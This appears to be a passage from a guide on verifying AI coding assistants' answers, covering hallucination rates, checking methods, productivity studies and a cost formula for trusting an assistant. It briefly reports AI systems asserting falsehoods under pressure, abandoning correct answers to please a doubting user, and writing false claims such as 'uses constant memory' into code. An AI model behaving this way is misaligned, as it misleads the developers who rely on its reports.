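General tests suggest that models are improving, though not steadily. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic system card, says that Claude Mythos Preview handled questions with a false premise honestly 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. But Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed standing instructions to assert something false when it judged the falsehood fairly harmless.

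The evidence from coding tasks mainly concerns mistaken premises. Dasu and colleagues phrased their impossible requests in different everyday ways. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests presented as a job for internal documentation, 56% of those supposedly from a "tech lead", 52% of those with a deadline, and 44% of those phrased as a quick question. Each phrasing covered only about 20 to 30 requests, so the middle of the ranking is uncertain. Still, models seem to have hallucinated more when a request sounded settled than when it sounded urgent. In the Constructor Institute experiment, GPT-4o mini likewise followed programmers who wrongly blamed the written requirements for a bug, and Liu and Gao found that a false assurance about a safety check made models miss vulnerabilities.

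When an assistant changes its answer after being challenged, it is hard to tell whether the first answer was wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and a developer replies to each one, "Are you sure? I don't think that's correct." If the assistant abandons half of its wrong answers and a quarter of its right ones, it changes 30 answers, 20 of which were right. The challenge looks effective because the assistant is more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, but most of the changes discard a right answer.

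An assistant can also be wrong when it sticks to its answer. DeepSeek, for example, rejected a correct version number from Sharma and colleagues' tool.

Challenging an answer with evidence is better than expressing doubt. In the Java example, a developer used to Python might write, "Shouldn't that be 4?" and get an apology and a wrong answer. A neutral version would be, "One colleague expects 2 items and another expects 4. What does the documentation for `String.split` specify, and what line of code would show it?" The developer can then run that line and, if the result contradicts the assistant, paste it into the chat. This gives the assistant a reason to change its answer other than pleasing the user.

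### Which signals deserve weight

Signs of doubt deserve more weight than signs of confidence. A specific caveat, a low percentage or two conflicting answers should each prompt a check, and a false alarm usually takes a few minutes to rule out. A high percentage, a fluent explanation or a second identical answer isn't a good reason to skip a check the developer would otherwise have made.

Conflicting answers are the most useful sign of doubt because they show that something is wrong and often suggest the test that would find it. A specific caveat is the next most useful. A low confidence percentage is weaker because it doesn't identify what might be wrong. A reversal under pressure deserves no weight unless the assistant cites something new that the developer can confirm, such as a line of documentation or a test result.

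It therefore makes sense to ask for things to check instead of a score:

> List every assumption this code makes about the library or our data that you haven't confirmed from the material I pasted. For each one, give me a line I can run that would show if it's wrong. If you ran anything yourself, show the exact command and its full output.

The list may be incomplete, and an assistant that is confidently wrong about a function won't include that function. But the developer can test each item on the list, unlike a statement such as "90% sure".

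## Checking an answer before using it

An assistant can list its assumptions, but someone still has to test them. Some checks take seconds and others take an hour, and none catches every kind of wrong answer. It makes sense to start with the quickest ones and continue only as far as the risk requires.

### Eight checks in order of cost

| Check | Rough time | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
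| Read the answer | 1–5 minutes | Misread requests, explanations that don't match the code | Invented names that sound right, subtle code errors |
| Compile or type-check | Under a minute | Invented functions and parameters | Wrong logic, omissions, false claims in comments |
| Run it | 1–5 minutes | Crashes, invented names on the lines that run | Wrong results on other inputs |
| Look up the source | 2–10 minutes | Invented packages, outdated calls, false claims about a library | Errors in the code's own logic |
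| Test edge cases | 10–30 minutes | Code errors, many omissions | Cases nobody thought of |
| Compare with a known-good version | 10–60 minutes | Wrong results that look plausible | Faults that both versions share |
| Ask another model | 2–10 minutes | Some slips and omissions | Errors that both models make |
| Ask a colleague | 15–60 minutes of their time | Misread requests, facts about the project that nobody wrote down | Whatever a busy reader skims |

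The times are estimates for a few dozen lines of code. Asking another model is quick, but it comes near the end because the reply needs checking too. If the answer names an unfamiliar package, the engineer has to look it up before running anything.

The easiest checks miss most of the mistakes that current models make. According to *CodeTD* (2026), about 78% of the incorrect programs that modern coding models write contain logical errors, meaning that the program does something other than what was requested. The share of faulty programs that type checkers catch depends heavily on the task. In tests by Miranda-Pena and colleagues, Pyright flagged 62% of GPT-4's faulty programs on one set of data-science problems and 20% on a set that used many more libraries. Half of the programs it flagged in the first set, and about two-thirds in the second, were correct.

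Comparing an answer with a known-good version is slower but finds more faults. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) compared 212 changes that developers had made to open-source projects with models' versions of the same changes. In one recurring fault, a function needed correcting in several places and the model corrected only some of them. Developers rarely have the right answer to compare with, but they often have something close. If an assistant rewrites a slow function, for example, the developer can run the old one to get the expected results.

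### Are invented functions the least dangerous mistakes?

Willison (2025) argued in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that developers worry too much about invented functions. Code that calls a nonexistent function fails as soon as somebody runs it, whereas a false statement in prose produces no such error. When the code fails, the developer can fix it or paste the error into the chat, and a coding agent can fix the error by itself.

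Willison considers mistakes far more dangerous when the compiler or interpreter doesn't catch them. Good variable names and convincing comments make code with such mistakes look finished. Neither careful review nor automated tests can prove that the code works, so developers also have to run it themselves and watch what it does.

Running a Python program exposes an invented function name only if the program reaches the call, because Python doesn't look up the function until then. Suppose an assistant writes `logging.alert("Payment failed")` in the code that handles a failed payment. Python's logging module has no `alert` function, but the program will work until the first payment fails. A type checker would find the mistake without running that line.

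Dasu and colleagues provide a broader test of the argument with a collection of 2,542 hallucinated answers. Of these, 47% would have failed because they installed, imported or called something that didn't exist. Another 43% would have compiled and run, but contained a false comment, name or explanation. In one case, they requested a program that counts the distinct items in a stream exactly using a fixed amount of memory, which is impossible. An answer could store every item in a set and add the comment "uses constant memory". It would count correctly in every small test but run out of memory on a large enough stream.

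The 43% figure weakens Willison's argument less than it seems to. Willison uses "hallucination" only for references to things that don't exist, and most of these answers contain other mistakes, which Willison considers more dangerous. The figure also depends on the choice of requests. Judging from the published shares, about three-quarters of the answers that would run came from requests for something theoretically impossible. On the solvable requests, the models hallucinated in 70 of 1,547 answers, and only about eight of those would have run with a false claim as the only sign of a problem. Developers should therefore seldom see this problem with everyday requests, but if they unknowingly ask for something impossible, they can't rely on running the code to find out.

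A more serious exception occurs when somebody has published a package under a name that models invent. Installing it raises no error and may run an attacker's code. An invented name can also match an unrelated package by accident. MiniMax-M2.7 recommended `pip install pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files, but that package is a machine-learning tool from 2015.

Willison is right that running code is an easy way to expose invented functions and parameters, but it is the wrong first check for packages. Willison's advice to prefer libraries that have been around for a while helps there, because models are more accurate about them and their history is easy to look up.

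### How people check in practice

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 written accounts from researchers who program. Each person described one task they had used an AI tool for and how they decided whether the result was acceptable. The team could classify 506 of the accounts:

| Reported check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
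| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared with a known result | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain its code | 2.8% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |
| Asked a second AI | 0.4% |

About half of the accounts mentioned only one check. Of the 88 people who described debugging, 31 reported only running the code, which can lead them to accept a fix that breaks other cases. Others were more careful, including one person who made two small data files with obvious answers and ran the code on them. But another admitted to reading less of the code as it grew more complicated and just running it to see what happened.

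These percentages are minimums, because people may not have mentioned every check they made. O'Brien and colleagues also counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the person clearly meant a test suite. For some tasks a quick look is enough, for example to check that the bars in a chart have changed colour.

The researchers also rated their confidence in their own evaluation on a five-point scale. Neither the kind nor the number of checks predicted that confidence, so feeling sure of an answer doesn't mean you have checked it well. The correlation with the number of checks was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Confidence correlated more strongly with the researchers' trust in the tool (0.33) and their belief that they could do the task alone (0.30). They may be trusting the tool instead of checking its answers, or the short written answers may be too crude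 a measure to reveal a real link between checking and confidence.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking whether a check brings in evidence from outside the exchange with the assistant. Running the code or asking the same assistant to explain it does not. A hand calculation, an older program or another person can provide evidence that is at least partly independent.

Nearly all of these researchers worked in the United States, mostly at universities, and they answered in mid-2025, when few of them used coding agents. There is no equally detailed study of professional developers. Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) say in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* that it remains unclear how professionals evaluate this code, and they plan 20 to 50 interviews to find out.

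Surveys suggest that professionals check more, but not always thoroughly. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In it, 82% said developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it. However, 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. In addition, 47% said their organizations had agents review code that those same agents wrote.

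Reviewing the code also doesn't cover everything an agent does, since an agent that deletes a file or reads a password may leave no trace in the code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely.

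Checking an answer is difficult largely because of the effort it takes. Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 developers for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). According to ITPro, 61% agreed that AI often writes code that looks correct but isn't reliable, and 38% said reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits from such findings.

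Some teams skip checks altogether. In another survey covered by ITPro, deploying untested code was most common in financial services (64%) and retail (63%). Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* summarizes data that the software-measurement company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. As teams used more AI, the median review took more than five times as long, and the number of incidents per pull request more than tripled. AI may not have caused all of this, since teams that adopt it may change other things at the same time.

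These pressures also make asking a colleague more of a burden. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes engineers burning out on reviews and reviewing less well as a result. A colleague can help more with a specific question, such as "Can an order have two invoices?", than with a request to look over 600 lines of code.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Suppose two models each answer 80% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and every question has three wrong options. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%. An answer they agreed on would then be right 98% of the time.

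Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option in 87% of cases. Both are right on 72% of questions and agree on a wrong answer on about 10%. An answer they agree on is now right only 87% of the time, a small improvement on the 80% for either model alone.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the votes didn't show which one.

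A better model, or one from a different company, can still make the same mistake as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more often when they are wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four got six of them wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, perhaps because they had learned the same misconceptions or because the questions were flawed. The sample was too small to rule out chance.

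None of these three studies used programming questions, but models also share errors when they review code for security flaws. A second model can catch fewer faults than an ordinary tool. Miranda-Pena and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini whether GPT-4's programs would run. It caught 43% of the faulty data-science programs, while Pyright, a type checker, caught 62%.

A second model is more useful if it supplies something to test:

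> This function should return the position of a value in a sorted list, or -1 if the value is missing. Find an input for which it gives the wrong result. Show the call, the expected result and the actual result.

If the call fails as the model predicted, the fault is real, however unreliable the model is. If the model finds no faults, the developer has learned little and still needs to test the edge cases.

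### Tests written by the same assistant

A test can repeat the misunderstanding that caused the bug. Suppose a shop's rule is "Delivery is free for orders of €50 or more", and an assistant writes both the function and its test:

```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    return 0 if total > 50 else 5

def test_delivery_fee():
    assert delivery_fee(50) == 5
    assert delivery_fee(51) == 0
```

The test passes, but an order of exactly €50 should have free delivery. The assistant misread "€50 or more" as "more than €50" in both the code and the test. If a developer later corrects `>` to `>=`, the test will fail, and the developer may think the correction is a mistake.

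Researchers call a test misguided if it passes on faulty code and fails on the corrected version. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that models write many more misguided tests when given faulty code than when given the corrected version. On average, only 3% of the tests written from faulty code exposed the bug by failing on that code and passing on the fixed version. Models that reason before answering were more prone to write misguided tests from faulty code.

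A model that writes tests in a fresh chat, given the requirement but not the code, can't copy the code's mistake, though it may misread the requirement in the same way. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) found that a written specification makes such tests more effective, but a person has to check that the specification is correct. Even then, model-written tests in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, although the models had received a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults.

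The safest approach is to write down a few expected results before reading the assistant's code. For the delivery rule, totals of 49.99, 50 and 50.01 are enough, with expected fees of 5, 0 and 0. The assistant can then quickly turn these into tests that are easy to check.

### Checking one answer with four claims

Suppose a Python script that downloads reports sometimes hangs overnight. A developer asks how to stop this and make the script faster, and the assistant replies with this code:

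```python
# pip install tenacity
import requests
from tenacity import retry

session = requests.Session()  # about 10 times faster

@retry(max_attempts=3)
def fetch(url):
    # timeout=10: no download can take more than 10 seconds
    return session.get(url, timeout=10).content
```

The answer makes four claims. It says that `tenacity` is a package for retrying failed calls, that `max_attempts` limits the number of tries, that a session makes the downloads ten times faster, and that the timeout fixes the hanging. Here is how the checks might go, with illustrative times:

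| Check | Minutes | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Read the answer and list its claims | 2 | Nothing looks wrong |
| Look up `tenacity` on PyPI and find its documentation | 2 | The package is real and has a long history |
| Run a type checker | 1 | `max_attempts` doesn't exist |
| Read how `tenacity` limits retries | 3 | The correct form is `stop=stop_after_attempt(3)` |
| Correct the code and download one report | 1 | The download works |
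| Time 50 downloads with and without a session | 5 | 48 seconds instead of 60, so 1.25 times faster |
| Look up `timeout` in the `requests` documentation | 2 | It limits the wait for more data, not the whole download |
| Download from a test server that sends one byte every five seconds | 10 | `fetch` is still running after a minute |

The invented parameter is the easiest mistake to find, but it is easy to repair badly. If the developer just deletes `max_attempts=3`, the error goes away, but `tenacity` will retry forever by default.

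After the first nine minutes, the developer has a program that runs and downloads reports but can still hang. A test with a silent server would also have passed, because the timeout works when a server sends nothing for ten seconds. Only the last two checks, which take 12 minutes, show that a slow server can keep the script waiting all night. The script needs a limit on total download time, such as the one curl's `--max-time` option sets, and the developer can test that limit with the same slow server.

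## Deciding how much to trust an assistant for each task

The last two checks on the download script took 12 minutes. They make sense for a script that runs every night, but probably not for one that fetches 50 files once while somebody watches. How far to trust an answer depends on how often the assistant is right, how much harm a mistake would do, and how easily a check would find it.

Developers can rely on an assistant too much, accepting wrong answers, or too little, rejecting right answers or never asking for them. Over-reliance often shows up as a bug or an outage. Under-reliance is harder to see because nobody notices when a developer spends an afternoon on something an assistant could have done in ten minutes.

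### What developers say they trust

Stack Overflow (2026) received 30,903 responses to its annual survey of developers, and 14,304 people answered a question about trusting AI output at work:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
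| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

How developers use AI fits these answers. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), they mainly use it to generate code in areas they know (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, where mistakes do more harm.

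Respondents also want assistants to cite sources, which is very important to 52.1% of them, important to 26.5% and somewhat important to 14.0%, or 93% in all. But a source only helps a developer who opens it, and the survey didn't measure how often respondents read the sources they were given.

Stack Overflow's trust figures for 2025 (31%) and 2026 (more than 87%) come from different questions, although it describes the change as a huge increase. The 2026 figure counts everyone who chose one of the four answers beginning "I trust it", including those who trust AI for low-risk tasks only. Stack Overflow (2025) asked how much people trusted the accuracy of AI output, and 3.1% trusted it highly, 29.6% trusted it somewhat, and 46% distrusted it.

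The 2025 and 2026 surveys offered different answers to their trust questions, so comparing them can make trust appear to rise or fall. A developer who tests everything an assistant writes could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind. Comparing the 33% who trusted AI's accuracy in 2025 with the 23% who trusted it for many tasks in 2026 would instead make trust appear to fall. A question about general attitudes to AI tools changed less between the surveys, and the favourable share rose only from 60% to 62%.

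Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported that trust fell from 40% to 29%, but that drop is doubtful too, because the 2025 survey had added a neutral option. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) acknowledges that this shifted some of the answers.

### Developers who felt faster but were slower

Surveys record developers' opinions of how much an assistant helps them, and those opinions can be badly wrong. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they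 could use AI for. When AI was allowed, most developers used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

Screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. Some said that using AI took less effort, which may be why the work felt quicker.

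The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long those tasks took (about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect). They could tell a long task from a short one, but they misjudged how AI would affect the time each took.

The setting was hard for an assistant because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and much of what mattered about them wasn't written down. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 96 Google engineers did the same realistic task. It estimates that AI cut the time the task took by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error.

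Developers use AI most on familiar code, where they can check the answer quickly but could also have written the code quickly themselves.

### Why the follow-up couldn't settle the matter

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, it announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) that the trial's data were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. It was also hard to record how long developers spent on one task while agents worked on several.

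METR (2026) reports that 30–50% of the developers who took part in the trial left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

In the raw results, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (margin of error: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of what participants said in interviews, but it considers the trial only very weak evidence of how much more. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects posts that presented the 18% as a proven gain.

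Developers may be able to pick out some of the tasks where AI helps. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. But TFD tried several cut-offs, favoured one that gave a larger difference, and didn't calculate a margin of error.

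Workers surveyed later were much more enthusiastic. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times across three versions of the question. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it quick to build things that matter little, such as an interactive dashboard for data that a simple chart would show.

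METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and lowered their estimates accordingly. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Developers need timed work to find out how much time a current assistant saves, because neither the 2025 slowdown nor the feeling of having had a productive day measures it.

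### Learning a library with and without help

Checking an answer takes skill, and heavy use of an assistant may keep a developer from acquiring it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. Half, chosen at random, could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI help.

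The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which would be 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. But everyone in it finished both tasks, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

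The gap was widest on questions about debugging. People without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which is probably how they learned. This result is a concern for anyone who plans to let an assistant write the code and then find the mistakes themselves.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
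|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

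The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what anyone remembered a month later. Still, the broad result agrees with other research. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that in controlled experiments, people repeatedly perform better while using AI, but their ability without it afterwards is unchanged or reduced, depending on how they interact with the AI. It adds that nobody has shown this effect across the profession. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most junior developers said that learning with AI was faster but shallower.

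A developer who will have to maintain code that uses a library has a reason to learn it properly, and can ask accordingly:

> I'm learning Trio. Explain what happens to the other tasks in a nursery when one of them fails, and link to the relevant documentation page. Don't write my code yet. I'll try it first and show you the result.

For a library that the developer will use once, having the assistant write the code may be the better choice.

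### A rule for deciding

The costs and benefits of using an assistant for a task fit into one formula:

gain = pS − V − (1 − p)[dR + (1 − d)W]

The gain is the average number of minutes saved compared with doing the task without the assistant. The symbols are:

- *p*: the chance that the answer is right
- *S*: the minutes a right answer saves, before subtracting the time spent checking it
- *V*: the minutes spent checking, including any colleague's time
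- *d*: the chance that the check catches a wrong answer
- *R*: the minutes wasted on a wrong answer that the check catches, such as writing the prompt and undoing the change
- *W*: the cost, in minutes, of a wrong answer that the check misses

Suppose *p* is 0.8, *S* is 30, *V* is 5, *d* is 0.9, *R* is 15 and *W* is 300. Then

gain = 0.8 × 30 − 5 − 0.2 × (0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 300) = 24 − 5 − 8.7 = 10.3 minutes

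The same assistant can be worth using on one task and not on another. Here is what happens when a missed mistake costs ten times as much, and when the developer checks more thoroughly:

| Cost of a missed mistake (*W*) | Checking time (*V*) | Chance of catching a mistake (*d*) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.90 | 10.3 minutes |
| 3,000 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.90 | −43.7 minutes |
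| 3,000 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.99 | about 0 |
| 300 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.99 | 5.4 minutes |

The second row shows over-reliance. A quick check was enough when a mistake wasted five hours, but not when it wastes fifty. The thorough check removes the loss, but the developer might as well do the task alone. In the last row, the developer loses about half of the gain by using the thorough check where the quick one would do.

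A more thorough check is worth its extra time if

extra checking time < (1 − p) × (increase in d) × (W − R)

When a missed mistake wastes 3,000 minutes, the right-hand side is about 54 minutes, so the ten extra minutes are worthwhile. When it wastes 300 minutes, the right-hand side is only about five minutes, so they are not.

An assistant doesn't need to be right very often to be useful. Imagine a throwaway script that renames some files in a copied folder, and a change to the code that bills customers. With made-up but plausible values, and *S* = 40 and *R* = 5 throughout:

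| Task | *p* | *V* | *d* | *W* | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming script, quick look at the result | 0.70 | 3 | 0.95 | 20 | 23.3 minutes |
| Billing change, quick look at the result | 0.95 | 3 | 0.70 | 5,000 | −40.2 minutes |
| Billing change, full set of tests | 0.95 | 25 | 0.98 | 5,000 | 7.8 minutes |

If a developer doesn't ask for the script because the assistant gets 30% of such scripts wrong, they miss out on saving 23 minutes each time. Merging the billing change after a quick look, because the assistant is nearly always right, loses 40 minutes on average, though the habit can seem successful for months because usually nothing goes wrong.

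*V* is easy to underestimate because it often falls on somebody else. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies and found that coding agents made developers more productive, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. As a result, the companies' software output rose by less than the gains in coding would suggest.

*d* depends on the developer as well as the check. In the first example, if weaker knowledge of the library lowered *d* from 0.9 to 0.8, the gain would fall from 10.3 minutes to 4.6.

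*W* is usually the hardest value to estimate, so it can help to calculate the value of *W* at which the gain is zero. In the first example that is 815 minutes, or nearly 14 hours. The developer then only has to judge whether a missed mistake would waste more or less time than that.

The formula ignores the time lost when a check rejects a correct answer, and the value of what a developer learns by working without the assistant. It also uses averages, which are a poor guide when a single mistake could leak customers' data or destroy the only copy of a database. For such tasks, a team should decide which checks are compulsory, regardless of the formula's result.

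### Keeping a log of 30 answers

Published error rates can't supply *p*, because they come from other people's questions and usually from older models. A developer can estimate it by keeping a log, with entries like these:

| Model and tools | Task | Expected time without AI | Actual time, with checks | Confidence before checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, web search | Parse a date format | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 90% | Right, used |
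| Model A, web search | Find a memory leak | 90 minutes | 110 minutes | 70% | Wrong, caught by a test |
| Model A, no tools | Write an SQL query | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | 50% | Right, but rejected at first |

Before logging an assistant's answers, it is best to decide what counts as right, for example that the code's behavior needed no changes and the explanation had no errors that mattered. The log should cover 30 consecutive answers of roughly the same kind, since a log of memorable ones will mostly contain very good and very bad answers. Engineers also need to record how long they expect each task to take before they start it, because METR's participants predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest but misjudged afterwards how much AI had helped.

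If 24 of the 30 answers are right, the estimate of *p* is 24/30 = 0.8. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/30) ≈ 0.14

so the true value probably lies between 66% and 94%. That is a wide range, but it can be enough for a decision. With the values from the first example, the gain would be somewhere between zero and about 21 minutes, so using the assistant is a reasonable bet. If a missed mistake costs 3,000 minutes, the result ranges from a loss of about 92 minutes to a gain of about four, and the quick check clearly isn't good enough.

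Halving the margin of error takes four times as many answers. Splitting the log into three kinds of task, with ten answers each, widens the margin to about 25 points. If many questions concern the same library or bug, the true margin is somewhat wider than the formula gives. The formula is also misleading if all 30 answers are right, because it gives a margin of zero even though an assistant that is wrong nearly 10% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all 30 right.

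Some mistakes only show up weeks later, so it helps to review the log after a month and correct it. Even then, 30 answers are too few to estimate *d* well. If six were wrong and the checks caught five, *d* could easily be 0.6 or 0.95. A better way to estimate it is to put a few known mistakes into some code and see how many the usual checks find.

To measure *S* properly, a developer can borrow METR's method by listing the next 20 tasks, writing down an expected time for each, and tossing a coin to decide which ones to do without AI. A sample of 20 tasks will reveal only a large difference. The list has to include tasks that would be miserable to do by hand, because leaving those out spoiled the second trial.

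A developer can also use the log to see which way they tend to err. Suppose they used 19 of the 24 right answers and rejected the other five, and used one of the six wrong ones. Rejecting the five right answers wasted time, and using the wrong one may have done more or less harm than that, depending on the task. If most of the rejected right answers were simple scripts, the remedy is to run such scripts on test data before rejecting them. If the wrong answer they used was a database change, the remedy is to check database changes more strictly, without trusting the assistant less on other tasks.

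A log of an assistant's answers covers only the tasks a developer chose to give it. Someone who gave up on assistants in 2023 after they invented a few functions may still be avoiding tasks that current models do well. The 12.3% of Stack Overflow's respondents who don't trust AI for most work may include some of these people, along with others in whose work mistakes are unusually serious. Developers can check with little effort whether they are avoiding such tasks by giving an assistant one low-risk task a week that they would normally do themselves, and logging the result like any other.

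### When to start a new log

The estimate of *p* applies only to one model with one set of tools. The developer needs a new log when the model changes, when the assistant gains or loses web search or access to the code, or when the developer moves to a different kind of work. Each entry should record the model, because companies sometimes replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

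Estimates of how much an assistant helps can become too low within months. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them up to eight hours to make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The study compared only these two models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

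However, a higher benchmark score isn't a reason to drop a check. The two models at the top of Epoch's benchmark index still fell short of Epoch's staff standard when Hong tested them on real work. It is safer to use the old estimate of *p* as a first guess, keep the old checks, and relax them as the new log fills up.

Thirty answers are too few to detect a modest improvement. If the old model got 24 of 30 right and the new one gets 27, the difference is 10 percentage points with a margin of error of about 18. A developer can learn more by saving some old questions with their confirmed answers and putting them to both models on the same day. The set should include questions that the old model got right. An assistant's answers vary between attempts, so even an unchanged model will get some of its old failures right on a second try. A set made up only of those failures would make any new model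 look better than it is.
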